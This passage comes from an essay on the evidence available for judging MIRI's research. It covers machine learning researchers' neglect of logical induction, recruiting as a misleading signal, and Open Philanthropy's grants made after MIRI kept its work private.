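The lack of advocates in 2017 correctly suggested that machine learning researchers would not take up logical induction. In 2018 MIRI agreed that they weren't using it, and said that "they're not supposed to", because the theory was meant to make its authors less confused. On that view, machine learning researchers would have ignored the theory whether it was good or bad, so their neglect was almost no evidence of its quality (a likelihood ratio close to 1). But MIRI then needed to give outsiders another way to tell whether it was becoming less confused,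 which was harder because it kept research private. Early uptake was also a poor guide to MIRI's work on reflective oracles, which found serious users only years later.

Recruiting was the most misleading signal. MIRI's hiring was going well at the end of 2019, a year before its leaders gave up on the work that many of the recruits had joined to do. The recruits had to decide whether to join before they could read the research, so their decisions, though not foolish, were not evidence about the research.

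With its 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy greatly increased its yearly support for MIRI after MIRI had made its main work private, and it published no new argument that the research was valuable. Open Philanthropy may have had good private reasons, and it was candid about how little vetting it had done. But even if the project had succeeded, other donors could not have told from the published record whether Open Philanthropy had judged it well or been lucky, so the case against the grants does not depend on how the research turned out.
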